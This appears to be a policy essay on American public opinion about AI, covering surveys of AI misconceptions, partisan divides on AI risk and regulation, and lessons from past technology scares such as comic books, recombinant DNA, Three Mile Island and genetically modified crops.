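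The belief that AI retrieves stored answers describes current systems even less accurately. A program that recites from a database or a script can't solve a problem that nobody has solved before. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the previously unsolved Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

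Experts underestimated this too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which collects regular forecasts from 339 specialists in industry, universities and elsewhere. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Aigazine reports that the experts put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One of these happened about a year after they answered. Events with a 20% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove the forecast was bad. But it is a reason not to treat experts' doubts about what AI will be able to do as a fixed standard for judging the public.

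Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of the researchers agreed. Someone who holds the public's view and thinks machines feel nothing will conclude that AI cannot do these jobs. If an AI then does one of them well, that person has to give up one of the two beliefs, and may decide that the machine has feelings. The public's assumption could therefore lead people to underestimate what AI can do and later to overestimate its capacity to feel.

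Not everyone underrates AI. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that in early 2025, 49% of Americans who used language models thought the one they used was smarter than they were. This belief is hard to call right or wrong, since a model can know far more than its user and still fail at something the user finds easy.

### Which way the errors push

The table sorts these beliefs by the evidence for them and the policy they seem to favor. The last column is inferred from what each belief implies, because none of these surveys measured whether correcting a belief changed anyone's support for a law.

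| Belief | Status | Likely effect on support for AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots look up stored answers or follow a script | Misconception | Less, because such a machine sounds harmless |
| Programmers wrote the rules that AI follows | Misconception | Less, because faults sound easy to find and fix |
| AI does only what people tell it to do | Misconception, if taken as a claim about behavior | Less for rules on loss of control; little effect on rules against misuse |
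| AI can state falsehoods with confidence | Well supported | More |
| Some AI is already sentient | Contested | Could go either way |
| AI could destroy humanity | Contested | More |
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | Goes beyond the evidence | More, including support for a complete halt |
| AI cannot pose such a danger | Goes beyond the evidence | Less |

The clearest misconceptions in these surveys make AI seem less dangerous, which is some evidence against the view that ignorance drives the demand for regulation. The Future of Life Institute likewise found that people who knew more about AI wanted heavier rules. But most of the survey questions tested knowledge of chatbots. Few could detect mistakes that make AI seem more harmful, such as the exaggerated claims about water and electricity use made in disputes over data centers, so the surveys can't show that public misconceptions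 on the whole favor the industry.

Factual beliefs may also matter less than trust. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes an analysis of AIMS data in which trust in the government, the AI industry and AI systems, along with perceived risk, helped predict support for both mild regulation, such as slowing development, and strong regulation, such as banning data centers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Teaching people how a language model picks its next word probably wouldn't change either figure much.

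Belief in AI sentience is the hardest to classify. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) warns that people who wrongly think an AI can feel might oppose safety measures, for instance because they see training it to keep its values in line with human ones as brainwashing, and might want to give it freedoms that would be dangerous if its aims were bad. But the same belief can make people more cautious. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build it. Caviola also describes the opposite mistake of denying the sentience of a system that can suffer, possibly in billions of copies.

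Many people would hold AI systems themselves responsible for harm, whether or not they think the systems are sentient. In the Wisconsin survey, 65% agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, although only 20% thought such systems could tell right from wrong. Respondents may have meant only that somebody should answer for the damage, and the question didn't ask whether the company should be responsible as well. A legislator who took the answer literally would have no obvious way to penalize a chatbot, since it has no money to pay a fine and prison would not deprive it of anything.

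## Whether opinion on AI is dividing by party

Most of these results are national averages, which can stay the same while the parties move apart. If the two parties are equal in size, average support for a rule is 60% whether it has the support of 60% of each party or 90% of one and 30% of the other. A senator from the less supportive party would see those two cases very differently.

Democrats and Republicans can divide at different speeds over how concerned they are about AI, whom they trust to govern it, and what policies they prefer. By the fall of 2026, they were far apart on which politicians they trusted with AI and moderately divided on how much regulation they wanted, though majorities of both parties wanted more. They had barely differed that summer on whether AI would be bad for the country, but polls in September found a wide gap on how serious its risks are.

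### How large a gap has to be

A small party gap may be due to chance. Pollsters usually publish a margin of error for their whole sample, but the margin on a party gap is larger, because each party's figure comes from fewer people and has an error of its own. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d × (p₁q₁/n₁ + p₂q₂/n₂))

p₁ is the share of Democrats who gave a particular answer, q₁ is the share who didn't, and n₁ is the number of Democrats in the sample. The other three letters stand for the same quantities among Republicans. The design effect, d, measures how much precision a poll loses when pollsters weight some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a national survey. The first wave, from February and March, had a design effect of 1.68,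 so its 1,330 interviews were about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample.

Take a poll with this design effect, 500 people from each party, and answers near 50%:

1. For each party, 0.5 × 0.5 / 500 = 0.0005, which makes 0.001 for the two together.
2. Multiplying by 1.68 gives 0.00168.
3. The square root of that is about 0.041, and 1.96 times 0.041 is about 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

A 5-point gap in such a poll may therefore be noise. A 20-point gap is almost certainly real, but its true size could be from 12 to 28 points.

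Showing that the parties are *dividing* is harder still, because it means comparing two gaps, each with its own margin of error. If two such polls interviewed different people, the 8-point margin on each gap would become a margin of 8 × √2, or about 11 points, on the change between them. An increase in the gap from 4 points to 12 could easily be chance.

The measured gap between parties also depends on how a pollster assigns people to them. In May, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans in its first wave expected AI's impact on the country to be negative. In August, it republished the same interviews with a different party grouping, which had 162 independents instead of 115, and the figures became 45% and 38%. This reduced the gap from 12 points to 7. The margin of error is a little over 7 points, so the party difference is clear under the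 first grouping but doubtful under the second.

### Concern

In 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew Research Center that they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The gap later closed, with 50% of one party and 51% of the other saying so.

The Annenberg surveys don't show the party gap reopening, at least up to the summer of 2026. Between the first wave and the second, in June and July, the share expecting a negative impact fell from 45% to 41% among Democrats and from 38% to 36% among Republicans. The remaining 5-point gap is within the margin of error, and so are both declines. Most respondents took part in both waves, so the results don't come from one unusual sample replacing another.

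The parties differed more on the second wave's questions about particular areas of life. The table shows the percentage of each party who expected AI to have a negative effect on each area.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Employment and jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57 | 45 | 12 |
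| Privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |

The margin of error on each gap is about 7 points, so all six gaps are probably real. The widest is on the environment, which divided the parties long before AI did, and the two narrowest are on privacy and children. Jacobson and colleagues found something similar among state legislators, who disagreed most when a use of AI touched an existing partisan dispute. In September, PBS News reported growing concern about AI's environmental impact under the headline *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Both parties may well have become more worried without being equally worried.

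September polls that asked about the danger or speed of AI found wide gaps between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll from later that month in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC (2026), which ran that poll, gives margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans. The margin on the 22-point gap is therefore about 6.4 points, so the true difference was probably between 16 and 28 points.

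These gaps are hard to reconcile with the near-equality in the summer. A difference in how strongly each party feels doesn't seem to explain them, because 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected a *very* negative impact in the second Annenberg wave. Opinion may have shifted in September, when warnings of extinction filled the news. Or the word "risks" may make people think of catastrophe, while a question about AI's impact makes them think of jobs and schools. Repeating the Annenberg question would be the simplest way to choose between these explanations.

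### Trust

Opinion has divided by party much more clearly on trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the share of each party that has little or no confidence in two institutions.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
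| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government on AI, but by February 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely to distrust it. This is presumably because Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. Many people asked about "the government" evidently think of whoever is running it, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they want an agency to have power over AI companies in the long run.

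The partisan gap in views of some technology companies has also widened. In a survey that Axios runs with the Harris Poll on the reputations of 100 well-known companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. These are differences in reputation scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the party gaps in other polls.

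Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Anthropic lost support among Republicans over this public quarrel, it didn't lose enough to create much of a gap. Perhaps most people never heard about the quarrel.

Democrats and Republicans differ much more when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better than Trump at regulating AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. In the same interviews, the gap was 12 points, by the original party grouping, on whether AI would be bad for the country,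 and 24 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate it.

The center points out that the 65-point gap on AI was the smallest among the eight issues it tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration and the economy, but the gap on prescription drug prices was nearly the same, at 66 points. Better evidence that AI is less partisan than most issues is that 22% of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

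Neither party has a reliable lead on AI. The polls differ mainly in how easily they let respondents avoid choosing a party. NBC News (2026) gave voters two ways to do so, while nearly everyone in a Fox News (2026) poll chose a party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which AI was the only issue where Republicans led, though the lead was within the margin of error.

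| Poll, 2026 | Republicans better | Democrats better | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 20% | 19% | 33% neither, 24% about the same |
| Fox News, April | 46% | 51% | Almost none |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 42% | 40% | Not given |
| Labow, September | 21% | 23% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |

Most voters seem to fall back on their usual party when they have to choose which would handle AI better, but more than half prefer neither when they don't have to choose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even among people who identify with a party, only about half told AP-NORC that their party was better equipped to handle AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage a week after the New York Times/Siena poll found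 none, so a campaign can find a poll to support either claim.

The political scientist Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg center thinks either party could gain a lot by convincing voters that it has the right approach to AI. But that also gives political entrepreneurs a reason to make AI a party issue.

Safety advocates might reduce the problem by relying less on trust in the current administration. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the public most trusts independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. A law that gives such experts a formal role in testing models might keep its support better when the president changes than a law that leaves everything to a federal agency. The parties could still fight over appointing the experts, though.

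### Policy

Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation, but the Democratic majority is larger. In Navigator Research's October poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more. Between the two Annenberg waves, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap went from 24 points to 22, which is not evidence that the parties are dividing or converging.

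Few Republicans oppose all regulation of AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow. Those are very different policies, because a company could probably follow broad principles without changing much.

Democrats and Republicans also share some priorities. About 8 in 10 adults, including similar shares of each party, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government. Support for protecting workers and promoting innovation was also similar across the parties. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

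China may be the issue most likely to divide the parties on catastrophic risk, since a safety rule that slows American companies could help Chinese ones. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to Politico's September poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

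A voter can consistently fear extinction from AI and oppose a slowdown. They might think that if American companies stopped, a Chinese company would build the dangerous system anyway, with fewer safeguards, and so prefer an agreement with China or better safety research to a unilateral pause. Another voter might think extinction is possible but very unlikely, and worry more about Chinese military power.

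Other polls found much more support for caution despite the competition with China:

- Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said it might cost the United States its lead.

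These questions offered different things. "Careful" is an attractive word. The Quinnipiac University Poll question on independent safety standards, which drew overwhelming support, didn't mention China, and it asked about a rule that might slow companies down as a side effect. Politico asked about slowing down itself and mentioned the risk of falling behind. Voters seem more willing to accept delay as a side effect of a safety standard than to support delay as a policy. This may help the sponsor of a frontier AI bill, but opponents will probably describe the same bill in Politico's terms.

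### What could push the parties apart

Beliefs about the economy may be one cause. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers asked participants how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in similar ways.

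The analysis produced four types of belief. The most optimistic people expected AI to assist workers and give consumers better and cheaper products. The most threatened expected companies to harm consumers and to replace workers to save money. The optimists favored helping workers adapt, for example through retraining, while those who felt threatened favored policies to delay or prevent job losses, including bans on some systems. These beliefs lined up with existing party preferences, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that political entrepreneurs could easily exploit them.

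A survey taken at one time can't establish whether people favor a party because of what they believe about jobs or believe what their party's leaders say about jobs. The study also concerned economic effects, so it doesn't show that the parties will divide over extinction risk. But a voter who wants to ban an AI system to save jobs and one who wants to ban it to prevent a catastrophe may support the same candidate, and opponents could then dismiss both as hostile to business.

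An experiment can test the influence of party leaders more directly, because the researcher decides who hears which message. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment in which American adults read about a new vaccine. Some read misinformation about it, and some of those then read a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation raised fear of the vaccine about equally in both parties. The correction reduced that fear only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and it worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans.

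If people respond to AI as they did to vaccines, a Democratic senator who tells Republicans that AI is dangerous will probably change few minds, and a Republican governor would persuade many more of them. But vaccines were already a bitter party issue in the United States, while many voters still don't know what their party thinks about AI. These voters might be more willing to listen to the other side, or they might follow their own leaders even more readily because they have no settled view.

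A related experiment tested what happens when people come to see AI itself as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them to accept the economists' consensus while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

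- A control group saw a blank screen.
- Another group read about a general bias that AI companies try to correct.
- A third read a light warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward sources favoring the opposing party.
- The last group read a stronger version of that warning. It included information about the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party.

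Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, by 0.93 after the light warning and by 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning therefore cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly.

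Participants who were strongly warned that the chatbot was biased wrote more to it and argued with it more, which suggests that they were defending their party's side. The chatbot still kept almost three quarters of its effect.

The experiment suggests that a misconception about AI would be harder to correct with a chatbot once voters associated the chatbot with the other party, although the experiment was about economics and doesn't show how people respond to claims about AI risk. Politicians already encourage such associations. Trump often calls AI "woke" and has signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and prominent Democrats have criticized AI for reproducing racial and other biases. Most people in the control group didn't yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, so politicians could still do a lot to shape what people think.

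### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 are a rough test of whether Republican voters follow him on AI risk. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton.

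Trump's tone changed further in early November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Republican voters weren't obviously following Trump on AI in September. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the two days after the "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and another 42% weren't sure. When asked what they prioritized on AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. Among Democrats, 80% chose safety, but the 7-point gap could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

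Most Republican voters in that poll may not have heard the remark yet, and later polls are harder to interpret. In YouGov's September 18–21 poll, only 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Trump may have persuaded some of them that the danger was exaggerated. But there is no earlier answer to the same question for comparison, so the gap between the parties could equally have come from Democrats taking the month's warnings seriously, or have existed already. Quinnipiac did repeat a question, and the share of all adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had changed little since March. The parties could still have moved in opposite directions without changing the overall share much.

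Support for regulation gives a little more reason to doubt that the remark had a large effect. In the summer, 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, and in October, three weeks after the remark, 61% wanted more regulation. Different pollsters asked these questions in different words, so the comparison could hide a modest effect, but probably not a collapse in Republican support.

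Republican voters also heard conflicting messages. Four days after the "hoax" remark, ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) described a split between Trump and the party's candidates. Rothschild reported that other Republicans took more nuanced positions and that Democrats had no unified plan. If people divide by party because they follow their leaders, disagreement among a party's leaders should slow that division. The division could speed up quickly if one party united behind a bill and the other against it.

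Trump may also have been following Republican voters when he made the November remark. Most of them already wanted more regulation before he spoke favorably of guardrails, and he did so just before an election in which unpopular positions could lose the party seats. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with others, such as security briefings or pressure from AI executives. The October polls were too early to measure whether his softer tone changed anyone's mind. A pollster could find out by asking Republicans YouGov's question about serious risks again. With 500 Republicans in each poll and the design effect in the earlier example, the share would have to move by about 8 points before anyone could be confident that the change wasn't chance.

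## What earlier technology scares did to policy

Historians have had decades to follow the rules that came out of older scares, so these cases can show long-term effects on the law that opinion polls from a single autumn can't. The scares over comic books, recombinant DNA, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change ended very differently. For each, we can ask what people feared, whether later evidence supported the fear, who turned it into politics, what rule followed, and whether the rule dealt with the real hazard.

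### Comic books

By 1954, Americans were buying about 1.2 billion comic books a year (Hastings, 2022, *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*). Children bought most of them, at ten cents each, and about a quarter were crime or horror titles. Youth crime seemed to be rising, and many adults blamed comics. "I think Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry," the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate subcommittee that April.

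Wertham had just published *Seduction of the Innocent*, based on his case studies of children. The scholar Carol Tilley compared it with his case notes after they became widely available in 2010. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, Wertham spread one 15-year-old's remarks across what appear to be five different boys, and left out the boy's comment that he had learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of a girl he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang and had trouble reading. The historian Nyberg thinks it is unfair to dismiss Wertham as a failed social scientist, because he was practicing a kind of psychiatry that looks at social influences on behavior. That may excuse his reliance on anecdotes, but it doesn't excuse changing what the children said.

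Even accurate case notes would have been weak evidence that comics caused delinquency. More than 80% of American teenagers read comics, so even if every delinquent read them, delinquents would have been at most 1.25 times as likely to be readers as teenagers in general. A psychiatrist who treated delinquents would have met many comic readers whether or not comics did any harm.

The Senate Committee on the Judiciary (1955) acknowledged that most experts thought crime comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent, and it called for long-term research. But it also wrote that the country should not take the "calculated risk" of selling such comics to children, and it rejected the idea that publishers could print what they liked unless someone proved harm "beyond a reasonable doubt".

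Teachers were the first to object to comics, in the 1930s, because they thought comics spoiled children's reading. Churches, civic groups and psychiatrists joined them later. In WNYC's *Comics on the Stand*, the author David Hajdu says states and cities had passed more than 100 measures against comics by the early 1950s. The Senate subcommittee flatly rejected government censorship, partly because of Canada's experience with it. Crime comics almost vanished from Canadian newsstands after a 1949 law, but sex magazines took their place and the crime comics gradually returned.

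Publishers instead censored themselves by adopting the Comics Code in October 1954. Its 41 provisions banned vampires, werewolves and any disrespect for policemen or judges. Within about two months, the Code's administrator had demanded changes to 5,656 drawings, a quarter of them to make women look less curvy. The Code was officially voluntary, but most wholesalers refused to carry comics without its seal. The number of titles fell from almost 650 to about 250 between 1954 and 1956, though Nyberg points out that television was also taking away readers.

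The clearest hazard in the Senate report was the advertising in comic books. One page offered throwing daggers, a hunting crossbow and a .22-caliber automatic by mail, and the only age check was a question on the coupon. The Comics Code did ban advertisements for knives, but most of its clauses restricted stories and drawings that nobody had shown to be harmful. Publishers loosened the Code in 1971 and 1989, and the last two publishers using its seal dropped it only in 2011, long after the fear of comics had gone.

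*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a pattern that has repeated with comics, radio, television and smartphones. People become alarmed about a new technology, often by linking it to a trend that already worries them. Politicians win credit for speaking up, then leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from one technology to the next. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and public concern shifts to that.

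This resembles the tech panic cycle of Grady and Castro, who advised legislators to wait until the fear had passed, but Orben is much less comfortable with waiting. By the time researchers know what a technology does, so many people and businesses may depend on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. Orben also thinks it would be too extreme to restrict every technology until its makers prove it harmless, so legislators may always have to gamble to some extent. The University of Cambridge describes a later report in which Orben and another researcher also complain that research on AI is too slow.

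### Recombinant DNA

Orben's cycle describes children's entertainment better than laboratory science. In the 1970s, biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing DNA from one organism into another's, and they had a usable answer within a few years.

Scientists feared that a modified microbe might cause an epidemic or resist antibiotics. Many of them worked with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a July 1974 letter in which the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked for a voluntary pause in two types of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance genes they did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass between bacteria.

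In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and worked out how to resume recombinant DNA experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each one. Physical containment eventually had four levels, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, which required airlocks and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using strains unlikely to spread to people.

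The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their funding. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces how the NIH then relaxed them:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | A general revision, with a procedure for making further changes after public notice and an open meeting |
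| January 1980 | Less containment for some work with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Less containment for other work, and changes to what scientists had to report |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with *E. coli* K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | A further revision, which kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

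Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979 but disagreed too much to pass any, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines because they were easier to revise. If a statute had set the 1976 containment levels, each later change to them would have required an act of Congress.

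Three decades of this research produced no new epidemic germ by accident. Strict containment might explain the first few safe years, but not the years after the NIH had lifted most of the restrictions. This is good evidence that the ordinary experiments were never very dangerous.

The guidelines did much less about deliberate misuse. In June 1982, the NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using the technique for biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against them already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly using genetic engineering to develop such weapons. An American laboratory guideline couldn't have stopped a Soviet program, but the case shows that a good rule about accidents can leave a worse danger unaddressed.

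### The Cambridge moratorium

*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had no say at Asilomar, later got one. In June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who called hearings. Vellucci was a practiced political entrepreneur who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. His hearings were theatrical, but he sensibly asked why, if the work was risky, it should be done in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

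The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists involved in the dispute. *Current Opinion* describes a ban only on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, whereas Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the moratorium by four months. It also appointed a review board of nine residents, none of them research scientists, to study the hazards.

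Public fear started the process, but the rules came from a board of a few residents who had studied the subject for months. The board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", a standard that seems strict enough to justify a permanent ban, but in January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. One of the city's additions put laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work, according to the National Library of Medicine. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight members in passing the board's rules.

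Harvard wasn't happy with the city's role. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes the university's efforts to have the federal government control the standards, and Fredrickson's staff had drafted a bill to preempt local rules. Neither produced a law.

*Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that Cambridge's ordinance, then the most restrictive in the country, made the city unexpectedly friendly to biotechnology firms. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that a settled ordinance gave banks some assurance that the city wouldn't suddenly ban the product of a factory they were financing. When Cambridge accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, the biotechnology company Biogen reminded officials to put them back. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own.

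Cambridge's boom is evidence against the claim that safety rules always drive business away, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused the boom. Firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Other firms, mostly in California, did look for places with fewer restrictions.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at a reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed. The operators, thinking the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

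After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, people feared that radiation would kill them, and about 140,000 fled. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened twelve days before the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, later estimated that two million people nearby had received an average dose of about one millirem, compared with about six from a chest X-ray.

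Opponents of nuclear power had been organizing for years before the accident at Three Mile Island, and in September 1979 they drew about 200,000 people to a rally in New York. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. In October 1979, the commission blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and complacent regulators more than faulty equipment. The same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977. Operators there had also cut the cooling water before they found the problem, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the Three Mile Island crew.

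Some of the response fitted this diagnosis well. The NRC required better training and control rooms. The utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of mishaps. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this unusual self-regulation worked because every company knew that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. The NRC also backed the utilities' efforts. AI companies have no such regulator behind their self-regulation, though the comic book publishers did not need one.

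Other results were expensive. A 1980 rule required an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each reactor, which was reasonable after a chaotic evacuation. But it let local governments stop a plant by refusing to take part. In 1983, Suffolk County, New York, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The utility finished the plant for about $6 billion, then agreed in 1989 to close it before it had operated commercially.

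In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that American reactors completed after the Three Mile Island accident typically cost nearly three times as much to build as those completed before it. The accident does not fully explain the increase, because costs were already rising. Utilities had also been canceling orders since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

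Not building reactors also led to deaths, because many utilities burned coal instead. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. The figure depends on what would have replaced the reactors, but even a much smaller number of deaths would be far worse than the harm from Three Mile Island. Critics of AI regulation are right to use nuclear power as a warning about excessive caution, but they should add that the same scare produced the training and incident reports that made the remaining reactors safer.

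### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified soybeans from the United States began arriving in Europe in 1996, a bad time to introduce them. That March, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel argues that failures like this made European governments much more willing to act on uncertain risks.

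Many Europeans feared that genetically modified crops would make them ill or damage the countryside. Some of them misunderstood the basic biology. In a 1996 Eurobarometer survey, only about a third of respondents correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified ones do. Other objections, such as dislike of the power of large seed companies, didn't depend on a misunderstanding of biology.

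Later evidence mostly did not support the health fears. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects and concluded that genetically modified crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about health in 2016, but found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. These weeds spread because farmers relied too heavily on crops that tolerate a particular herbicide.

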